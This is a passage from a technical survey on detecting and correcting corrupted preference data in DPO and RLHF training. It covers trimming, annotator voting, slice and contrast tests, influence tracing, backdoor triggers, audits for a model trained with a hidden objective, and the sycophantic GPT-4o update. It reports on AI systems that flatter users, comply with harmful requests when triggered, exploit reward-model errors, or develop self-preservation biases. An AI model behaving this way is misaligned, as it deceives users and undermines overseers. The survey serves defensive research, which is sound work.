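The trimming method that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026 is the only one here designed for deliberate flips in DPO. The developer chooses a number $K$, and the method discards the $K$ comparisons whose flips could change the gradient most, without trying to identify the false labels. For a log-linear policy, flipping a label doesn't change the size of this potential effect, so an attacker who only flips labels can't influence which comparisons the method removes. A softer version gives those comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

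The guarantee covers every possible set of up to $K$ flips, wherever they fall. Let $S$ be the sum of the $K$ largest potential effects, $\delta$ the next largest, and $N$ the number of comparisons. The average gradient then differs from that of DPO on honest labels by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + S}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term limits the error from removing honest comparisons, and the second limits the effect of the flips that remain. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, but setting $K$ higher than necessary removes more honest data.

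By the same reasoning, $K$ flips can change the gradient of plain DPO by at most $S/N$, which is never larger than the bound above, so that bound alone doesn't show that trimming helps. Yang and colleagues also derive a sharper bound, which replaces the first term with the actual error from trimming. The sharper bound could be lower than $S/N$ if the removed comparisons affect the model in much the same way as the rest. They state that their bounds don't imply an improvement over DPO for every attack.

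In their main experiment, they flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 comparisons from SHP, which they call a severe stress test. They trained simple log-linear policies on fixed text embeddings, not full language models. The table shows how far each policy ended up from one trained by DPO on unflipped labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two policies are identical. The penalty in the last two rows grows as the weights move away from their starting point.

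| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest potential effect | Flips towards a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The results for rDPO are the clearest evidence that tolerance to random noise doesn't extend to targeted corruption. When rDPO was given the true flip rate, it was the best method against random flips, with about a quarter of plain DPO's deviation. But its deviation was almost four times as large as plain DPO's when the flips were towards a chosen policy.

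Trimming did very well against the flips with the largest potential effect, because in that case it removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped. Against flips towards a chosen policy, it removed only 42% of the false labels, along with many honest ones, and did worse than plain DPO. With the penalty added, it did better than plain DPO, though most of that improvement came from the penalty alone.

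The defence causes some deviation even when nobody has attacked the data. With clean labels and $K$ still set to 30%, the deviation was 0.018 with trimming alone, 0.007 with soft trimming, and 0.069 with the penalty and no trimming.

At lower rates of corruption, trimming can do more harm than good. In a smaller experiment with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, trimming with the penalty roughly halved the deviation on SHP when 20% of the labels were flipped, from 0.076 to 0.038. With 5% flipped, it doubled the deviation, from 0.015 to 0.030, and it also did worse than plain DPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. A narrow attack would typically flip far fewer than 5% of the labels. The deviation is also averaged over prompts, so a reversal on one small topic would barely change it, much as it barely changes overall accuracy.

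### Spreading the labels among more people

Developers can also make corruption harder when they collect the data. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators who each label a small part of the data, because four of the 70 annotators behind one safety dataset could have corrupted nearly 6% of it.

How the developer assigns the work matters as much as the number of annotators. Suppose the developer splits the 100,000 comparisons in the car maker example randomly and equally among 70 annotators. Each gets about 1,430, of which only five or six concern the car maker. Four colluding annotators would label about 23 of the 400 comparisons on the topic, far short of the 160 flips needed for a tie. Reversing the preference would take more than 31 annotators. If the developer instead sends all questions about cars to the same few people, four could be enough.

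Random assignment protects much less when annotators write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. One annotator can then write many prompts about the car maker, or put a trigger into every prompt they write.

Wu and colleagues also suggest collecting many labels for each comparison and using the majority vote. If four of the 70 annotators are malicious and the developer picks three annotators at random for each comparison, the malicious ones will be the majority on about 0.7% of comparisons. With five annotators per comparison, this falls to about 0.07%.

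Honest disagreement makes the vote easier to swing. If a share $s$ of honest annotators prefers the fair answer and the malicious ones always vote against it, they can tip the expected majority once their share of the votes exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{2s}$$

To overturn a majority vote, corrupt annotators who all choose the minority answer must make up about 44% of all annotators when the honest ones split 90 to 10, 33% when they split 75 to 25, and 17% when they split 60 to 40.

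A reward model trained on the individual labels also follows the majority, so it reverses at the same point as voting does. Voting mainly increases the lead of whichever side is ahead. If false labels have already raised the share favouring the hostile answer to 72.5%, taking the majority of five independent votes per comparison would raise it to about 87%. With a fixed labelling budget, collecting five votes per comparison also leaves a fifth as many comparisons.

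Voting is more valuable against triggers, because there are normally no honest labels to counter the attacker's on prompts that contain the trigger. If other people also vote on those prompts, most of them will presumably choose the better answer, and the attacker will lose this advantage.

Repeated labels can also show which annotators are unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator and uses it to weight each comparison in training. The paper reports that very few public datasets have several labels per item. Such a score should identify an annotator who labels carelessly throughout. But an annotator who lies only about the car maker would change about five labels out of 1,430, which would hardly affect their score when honest people disagree on about a quarter of comparisons.

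Majority votes can be unstable even without an attacker. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated votes by five annotators on whether answers were harmful. Drawing the five only from the more consistent half of the annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

Some outvoted people may be right or have different values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Others may exaggerate or misreport their preferences to influence the final policy, a problem that *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies. Developers who accept every dissenting group leave room for a coordinated attack, but they would remove honest opinions if they treated all such groups as suspicious.

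Voting also can't protect labels from someone who changes them afterwards, such as the publisher of the dataset or the operator of a training platform.

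## Tests that can find a narrow change

If filters miss the false labels, a developer can still test the trained model for their effect. These tests examine the model's behaviour, so they work whether an annotator, a dataset's publisher or a training platform falsified the labels. But they have to cover the behaviour that changed, and most of the difficulty is in working out what to test.

### Scoring each topic separately

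Slice testing scores the reward model separately on each slice of the test set, such as one topic, one company or one annotator's comparisons. It needs trusted labels, since a corrupted model scores well on labels that contain the same corruption. It also needs enough comparisons in each slice to distinguish a reversal from chance.

Ten trusted comparisons were enough to check the car maker alone, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. But a developer who doesn't know the target has to check every plausible topic, and with 1,000 topics that rate would flag about 29 healthy ones. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% leaves 0.005% for each topic, which raises the 1.96 in the earlier sample-size formula to 4.06. To detect a fall from 73% to 27%, each topic then needs about

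$$n \approx (4.06+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{0.46^2} \approx 22$$

comparisons, or 22,000 for all 1,000 topics. That is a lot of careful labelling, but if the topics are equally common, finding the same reversal through overall accuracy would take about 7 million comparisons.

The developer would flag any topic on which the reward model gets seven or fewer of the 22 comparisons right. This catches a reversed topic 78% of the time, with a 6% chance of flagging at least one uncorrupted topic.

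The number of comparisons needed per topic grows slowly with the number of topics, from 17 for 100 topics to 27 for 10,000. Testing in two rounds takes fewer comparisons. For 1,000 topics, the developer can score ten comparisons per topic, then collect 20 new ones for each of the roughly 30 topics with four or fewer right, and flag those with eight or fewer of the 20 right. The whole procedure takes about 10,600 comparisons and catches a reversed topic 84% of the time, with about the same chance of a false alarm as testing in one round.

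Weaker changes take many more comparisons to find. If the corruption only removes the model's preference, so that accuracy falls from 73% to 50%, the test needs about 93 comparisons on each of the 1,000 topics. If honest annotators split 60 to 40, even a complete reversal takes about 144 comparisons per topic.

Healthy topics also differ in their normal accuracy. A topic with 60% accuracy would fail the test of seven in 22 about 0.7% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as one with 73%. The developer therefore needs to estimate the expected accuracy for each topic, perhaps from how often trusted annotators agree.

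Slice testing fails if the slices don't match the target. Suppose the developer scores all comparisons about cars together, and a tenth of them are about the car maker. Reversing the preference about that company lowers accuracy on the slice by only 4.6 points, and detecting that drop takes about 2,200 comparisons in that slice. The attack on questions beginning with "How" would be even harder to find this way, because those questions come up in almost every topic.

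Splitting the data by annotator has a similar weakness. If trusted people relabel about 17 comparisons from each of 70 annotators, that is enough to find someone who reverses every label. But like a reliability score, this check would miss an annotator who lies only about the car maker.

Preferences this narrow occur in real reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The model showed no preference for answers with lists on 512 varied prompts, but strongly preferred them on 64 prompts asking for how-to guides. Nobody is known to have planted this preference, and a test on the varied prompts alone would have missed it.

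### Changing one feature of an answer

Contrast testing takes an answer, changes one feature and checks whether the score moves. To test for a bias about the car maker, a developer could replace its name with a rival's, or turn a favourable sentence about it into a hostile one. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measure a reward model's bias towards a feature $A$ as the average difference in score,

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\,\big]$$

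where the two answers to prompt $x$ are as similar as possible in every other way.

Such a bias can be hard to detect in ordinary pairs because their answers also differ in accuracy, length and tone. Suppose these differences make the score gap vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the corruption adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that is hostile to the car maker. Detecting the shift would take about 125 pairs in which exactly one answer is hostile, but an ordinary test set might contain only a few. In a contrast pair, most of the other differences cancel. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, eight pairs are enough, and the developer can write as many contrast pairs as they need.

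A contrast test measures how much the score changes, so it can find a bias too small to reverse many rankings. It often needs no human labels, because replacing one company's name with another's usually shouldn't change the score much.

The attack on named companies and groups shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of pair. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write matched answers, one favourable to the target and one hostile. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored the favourable answer higher 64.4% of the time, compared with 95.5% for models poisoned to reward favourable mentions. Models poisoned the other way scored the hostile answer higher 88.2% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same. The test was somewhat easy, because 500 of the 2,000 comparisons added to the training data paired answers in the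 same way.

The clean model's 64.4% shows why a contrast test needs a baseline. A preference for friendly answers isn't by itself evidence of corruption, but a much stronger preference for one company than for its rivals would be suspicious.

Contrast tests have also found large biases in reward models that do well on ordinary benchmarks. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers. This lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% across five reward models. A developer can also edit the prompt without changing the task. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this with demographic details irrelevant to the request, and finds that they affect the reward model's scores.

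The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried to automate this step. A language model uses sampled answers and their scores to propose features that might raise the reward model's score. Other models add or remove each feature with minimal edits. The search keeps the features that raise the reward model's score but make answers worse according to a separate judge model, proposes variations on them, and repeats. Of the 17 candidates that survived a final round of checks, 10 had statistically significant effects on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

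One discovery was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers on political questions when they had triple spaces between words. The search found this partly by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typing error. From that answer, the language model generated the hypothesis that the reward model favored misspellings. The hypothesis was false, but two rounds of variations on it led to extra spaces.

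A search like this could miss a bias about the car maker for two reasons. The sampled answers may never mention the company, so nobody would propose the feature. The judge also may not dislike hostile answers that are well written, and the search would then discard the right candidate.

Once a developer knows the feature, contrast pairs can also help remove the bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds the unwanted feature to rejected answers, keeps the preferred answers unchanged, and trains the reward model further on these pairs. This improved results for all three models on two tests of reward-model bias.

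### Comparing with a reward model trained on trusted data

A developer who can't list the possible targets could train a second reward model on separate, trusted comparisons and look for topics on which the two models rank pairs of responses differently. These pairs need no labels, so the developer can score far more of them than in a slice test.

Two reward models trained on uncorrupted feedback also disagree fairly often, so the developer should look for disagreement concentrated on one topic. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of pairs in general and on 80% of pairs about the car maker. Even with 1,000 topics, about 11 pairs per topic would be enough to find the difference, and scoring hundreds per topic would take little compute.

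The second model doesn't have to be good enough to train a policy. Shen and colleagues' models for HH-RLHF came close to their final accuracy with a quarter of the data, so a fairly small trusted dataset may be enough. The dataset may not even need comparisons about the car maker. Without them, the second model would probably judge answers about the company much as it judges answers about other companies, which is roughly what honest annotators do.

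An experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, in which a clean reward model ranked the poisoned policy's answers, supports this approach. In the early rounds, the clean model rarely picked answers with the mentions the attacker wanted, although the poisoned reward model already ranked those answers higher. The clean model picked them often only once most answers contained the mentions.

The clean model could have picked these answers without preferring the mentions. If 95% of the answers mention Coca Cola, a reward model that ignores the name will pick one that mentions it 95% of the time. The disagreement between the two reward models is therefore easiest to see early, so a developer should compare them on answers from before the policy was trained against either. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't train the policy on the clean model's choices, so their experiment doesn't show how well a clean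 reward model would have stopped the attack.

The comparison fails if both datasets contain the same corruption, which could easily happen if both draw on the same public source. It also can't find a trigger unless some of the test prompts contain it. The trusted annotators may also have different tastes, so disagreement on a topic is a reason to read the comparisons about it, not proof of an attack.

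### Tracing a behaviour back to the comparisons

Tracing starts from a suspicious behaviour and looks for the comparisons that caused it. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how the trained model would change if one training comparison had slightly more weight. For a training comparison $d$ and a small set of trusted comparisons, the influence is

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

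Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training comparison $d$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Giving $d$ more weight moves the model's parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(d)$. Multiplying this direction by the gradient of the trusted loss gives the resulting change in that loss. A comparison with a large positive value makes the model worse on the trusted set, so it is suspect.

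Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so chance would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for outlier filters and similar scores.

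They also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

The trusted set can be small, but it has to be relevant. Fifty comparisons were enough, but using a trusted set from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.620.

An AUC of 0.80 is less useful when false labels are rare. Suppose 250 of 100,000 comparisons are false, and the influence scores of false and honest comparisons follow normal curves of equal width. To catch half of the false ones, a developer would also have to flag about 11,700 honest ones. Tracing should do better on a narrow target, because comparisons about other subjects would have little influence on trusted examples about the car maker. But a developer who uses those examples already suspects the car maker and could read the 400 comparisons about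 it instead.

Tracing is also fast enough to check many suspicions. For 100,000 comparisons, Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients, then 92 seconds to calculate the influences. At that rate, checking 1,000 topics would take about another 26 hours, if each topic had a trusted set.

Comparing the model's internal activations instead of its gradients takes less compute. The interpretability company Goodfire used this approach to trace an unplanned flaw in OLMo 2 7B, a model with public training data. After DPO, the model still refused some harmful requests but complied with them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The instruction therefore acted much like a planted trigger.

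Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a way to find the training comparisons linked to a change in a model's behaviour. The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model used to refuse but had started to answer, and averaged the difference in activations between the new answers and the old refusals. They calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training comparison, then ranked the comparisons by how closely their differences matched the average. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 comparisons and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those 30,000 instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

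Grouping the data by source worked even better. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the four worst models' data reduced harmful answers by 84%. A developer who records where each comparison came from can remove a bad source without identifying every bad comparison in it.

The ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each comparison. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise reports that simple methods of this kind perform about as well as influence functions and run more than ten times faster. But when Goodfire removed only a small number of comparisons, both of the more expensive methods did better. That result is probably more relevant to detecting a narrow attack, which may involve just a few hundred comparisons.

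The same ranking method failed on a more diffuse behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO on about 260,000 comparisons. Removing the 60,000 closest-matching comparisons did not reduce the rate. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons produced the full effect, so no small group of comparisons was responsible.

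*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem with supervised fine-tuning data. For most behaviours, none of the tracing methods it tested beat removing documents at random. The methods worked when the researchers had mixed a known set of harmful examples into harmless data. Targeted corruption resembles that case, because a limited set of comparisons causes the whole effect. Tracing should therefore work better against a targeted attack than against most accidental biases.

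All of this assumes that someone has noticed the behaviour. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* tries to avoid the need for that by predicting from the comparisons, before training, which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. The predictions matched what the model learned with an $R^2$ of 0.9. This is promising, but the method could fit well on average across behaviours and still miss one that affects 0.4% of the data.

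### Auditing the finished model

Developers also audit finished models for hidden behaviour, and access to the training data seems to help a lot. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model and its training data all succeeded by finding the few training documents that described those errors. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. Anthropic later built a similar model from an open Llama model and again found that simple methods based only on prompting did not uncover the objective.

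*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of backdoor detection, used about 800 backdoored models built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or respond negatively, and others made it speak badly of one famous person. The test covered supervised fine-tuning, so its results may not carry over to models trained on comparisons.

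General benchmark scores barely revealed the backdoors. Average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of that of a model given the same fine-tuning without the poison. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, while those that made answers negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest developers could treat an unusual TruthfulQA score as a warning sign.

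This sign would be hard to use in practice. The researchers saw the change by comparing against a matching clean model they had trained, which a developer who suspects an attack wouldn't have. Developers would also normally take a higher TruthfulQA score as an improvement. Most of the backdoored models were trained on only a few thousand examples, 10% of them poisoned, so their side effects are probably larger than those of a few hundred false labels among 100,000. In a post about the project, Hughes and colleagues describe fine-tuning attacks like these as unrealistic.

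They then tried to recover the triggers. They added the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some models had become so easy to manipulate that the ranking was of little use. In one case, 97% of random tokens also made a model label harmful prompts as safe. A developer who saw this would at least know that something was wrong with the model.

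This test favours the tester in two ways. The researchers put the real trigger on the list, so the tester didn't have to think of it, and the results show only whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. The tester also has to know which behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because many harmless phrases act like triggers in ordinary models. An instruction to respond in Spanish, for example, changes everything that follows.

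The attack on a famous person worked whenever the conversation was about that person, so there was no trigger word for a token search to find. This also makes slice and contrast tests well suited to detecting it. Anyone who compared the model's answers about a few dozen public figures, including this one, would probably notice the hostility.

### Triggers close to the real one

A search for a trigger doesn't always have to be exact. Fu and colleagues tested this in PoisonBench using years as triggers. They added a stated current year to every prompt, marking the poisoned comparisons 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones 2022 or 2023. The poisoned comparisons made up 3% of the data. After DPO, they also tested years that weren't in the training data. The table shows how helpful the answers were, as scored by a separate reward model.

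| Year in the prompt | Role in training | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Absent | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | Absent | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | Clean | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | Clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | Absent | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | Absent | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models had apparently learned something like "2024 or later", so a tester who tried any of the later years would have found the problem. In a separate attack on truthfulness, the unseen year 2027 lowered Llama-3-8b's score to 52.5, compared with 62.5 for 2024.

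Version numbers gave a similar result, although the effect on Llama-3-8b was weaker for version numbers further from the poisoned ones. Its helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean versions, 50.1 for version 1.1, which was in the poisoned data, and 56.3 for the unseen version 1.4.

*ToxScreen* contains a related case, again with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases referring to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered compliance up to 97% of the time. Similarity between the names may not explain all of this, since random tokens triggered compliance about half the time in a test of the same base model.

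An inexact search therefore has some chance of finding the trigger if it belongs to a natural family, such as years, versions or politicians, but a made-up word or an odd phrase may have no close neighbours. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with a particular two-word phrase. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor, and nothing in its behaviour reveals what the phrase is. The paper therefore looks for traces of the trigger in the model's weights.

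Testers have almost no chance of guessing such a phrase. Even a list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million ordered pairs, and each pair would need many test prompts. If no test includes the phrase, every slice and contrast pair looks normal, the trusted reward model disagrees with the corrupted one no more than usual, and nobody sees a behaviour to trace.

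## Systematic errors that nobody planned

Honest annotators can also make errors in the same direction. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the car maker hid a brake fault, and many annotators believe it. They might then choose the hostile answer in 290 of the 400 comparisons about the company, the same split that a saboteur gets by flipping 250 labels that favored fair answers. If the labels are the same, the reward models will be too, and any filter or test that uses only the comparisons will give the same results.

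Unplanned systematic errors differ from random label noise because their probability depends on the subject, and from targeted corruption because nobody intended them. The earlier calculations with local corruption rates still apply because they don't depend on motive.

### Flips that depend on the answers

Annotators who skim long answers may miss a mistake near the end and choose the answer that looks more thorough. Inattention alone would make them no worse than guessing, but a misleading appearance can make them wrong more than half the time. Suppose labels flip 60% of the time on the 5% of comparisons with the longest answers, and 10% of the time on the rest. The average flip rate is only 12.5%, but the majority preference on the longest answers reverses. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer answer A in one of these comparisons, only 42% of the labels would favour it.

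Correcting for the average flip rate, as rDPO does, makes the error slightly worse by lowering the model's probability for A from 42% to 39%. Correcting for the local flip rate of 60% would restore it to 90%.

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, called FA-DPO, therefore estimates a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each comparison:

$$\varepsilon = \sigma(\omega \cdot h + \omega_0)$$

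The features $h$ are the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, perplexities (how improbable each text is under the policy) and DPO scores. Swapping the answers leaves $h$ unchanged, so the estimated rate doesn't depend on which one the annotator chose. Training fits the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$ along with the policy.

If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded preference, the loss is

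$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. A comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has no effect on the policy, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so training favours the answer the annotator rejected.

Two explanations can fit the same labels. If 42% of labels on a long pair favour A, it may be that 90% of careful annotators prefer A and 60% of the labels were flipped, or that no labels were flipped and most people prefer B. FA-DPO has to distinguish these cases using what the policy has learned from other comparisons, so it begins with a warm-up phase that fits the flip model with the help of a partly trained policy. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and between 97% and 99% with it. The theory is similarly circular, because the proof that the policy is learned correctly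 assumes accurate flip rates, and the proof that the flip rates converge assumes an accurate policy.

The researchers tested FA-DPO on simulated flips. They gave each comparison a flip probability from a formula of the same form, with random starting weights, and flipped the label wherever that probability was above a threshold. They adjusted the formula to control how many labels flipped. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test labels for Pythia-1B, a small language model. In HH_Golden, the preferred answers are much better than the rejected ones.

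| Labels flipped | HH_Golden: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | UltraFeedback: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

DPO's accuracy on HH_Golden fell by almost one percentage point for each percentage point of labels flipped, much faster than one would expect from random flips. The threshold rule flipped every comparison of certain kinds, so the policy learned the wrong order for them. rDPO did better than DPO when 10% or 20% of labels were flipped, but worse at 40%.

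FA-DPO's advantage also held for larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, its accuracy was 78.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.0% for DPO.

These tests suit FA-DPO because the simulated errors have the form it assumes. The researchers let it use only the length features, to make the match less perfect, but length still helped determine the flips. Only the runs with no added flips tested it on errors the researchers hadn't made themselves. In those runs, FA-DPO raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by about five points over DPO, but the policy's answers were no better. They beat the starting model's answers 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

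None of the features identifies a topic, so FA-DPO in this form would probably miss 250 false labels about the car maker. If a developer added a feature for the company, the method might correct those labels, but it might also wrongly change labels that reflect an honest and well-founded dislike of the company.

### Correct labels that teach a bias

Feedback can teach a bias even when every label is right. A label records which answer is better but not why, so if a model's better answers share some irrelevant feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature too. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers shared such a feature and trained it with ordinary RLHF.

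Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it gave either a helpful answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor, often harmful answer that didn't, with roughly equal probability. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12%, only the rejected answer did.

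When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Twenty crowdworkers who judged 1,000 of the prompts showed much the same pattern, with figures of 36% and 1.3%.

Training on these comparisons with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. Only about a fifth of the prompts in this dataset contain "can you", so the behavior must have spread to prompts without the phrase.

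Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, and all nine became more common. Six were sexism, populism, militarism, and promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. The other three were tendencies that might help an AI system pursue other goals: self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning.

The size of the effect depended on how much better the answers mentioning AI were than the others. When they were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share of answers mentioning AI didn't rise.

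The biased comparisons had a weaker effect on models that lacked the link between quality and the word. When Hahm and colleagues trained such models on them, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the first model's rise to 100% therefore probably depended on its existing tendencies. Still, mixing 5% of the biased comparisons into ordinary HH-RLHF data produced about as much amplification under best-of-N as the full biased dataset did.

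Clean reward models didn't solve the problem either. Four from other developers scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar, but using them for best-of-N selection still made the word more common because the answers that contained it were better.

Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward-modelling methods meant to resist irrelevant features. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the bias reached 100%. InfoRM, which is designed to discard information unrelated to the preference, held it to 59%, and RRM, which adds pairs containing answers to other prompts, held it to 67%. But the policies trained with InfoRM and RRM improved less: their win rates against the starting model reached only 64% and 70%, compared with more than 90% for WARM.

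Repeating RLHF with new comparisons from the latest policy suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but again lowered quality somewhat. In most of the newer pairs, both answers mentioned AI, so the word no longer distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one.

The paper also proposes a detector, which samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they form two clusters with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but only 44% of them contained it. The detector seems better at showing that a model has a problem than at finding the prompts that cause it.

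"Alignment tampering" requires no intention on the model's part, though the term suggests a scheme. The researchers introduced the link between quality and bias themselves, and made it extreme by training on answers that lacked the bias and were deliberately unhelpful and harmful. They leave open whether such a link arises in normal training.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, is a systematic error that reached a widely used model. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

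The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, its offline evaluations "generally looked good". A small number of users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different versions to different users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it launched the update because of the positive results from users.

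The A/B tests had much the same weakness as a test set drawn from a corrupted pool of comparisons. The reward included users' approval and the tests measured it, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, supports much of this account. Four of them said users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The two accounts are less consistent about warnings before launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, while three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

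It is well established that the update was sycophantic and that users in the A/B tests liked it, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI's "early assessment" is that several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

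This interpretation is plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. If so, the new rating signal can't be the whole explanation.

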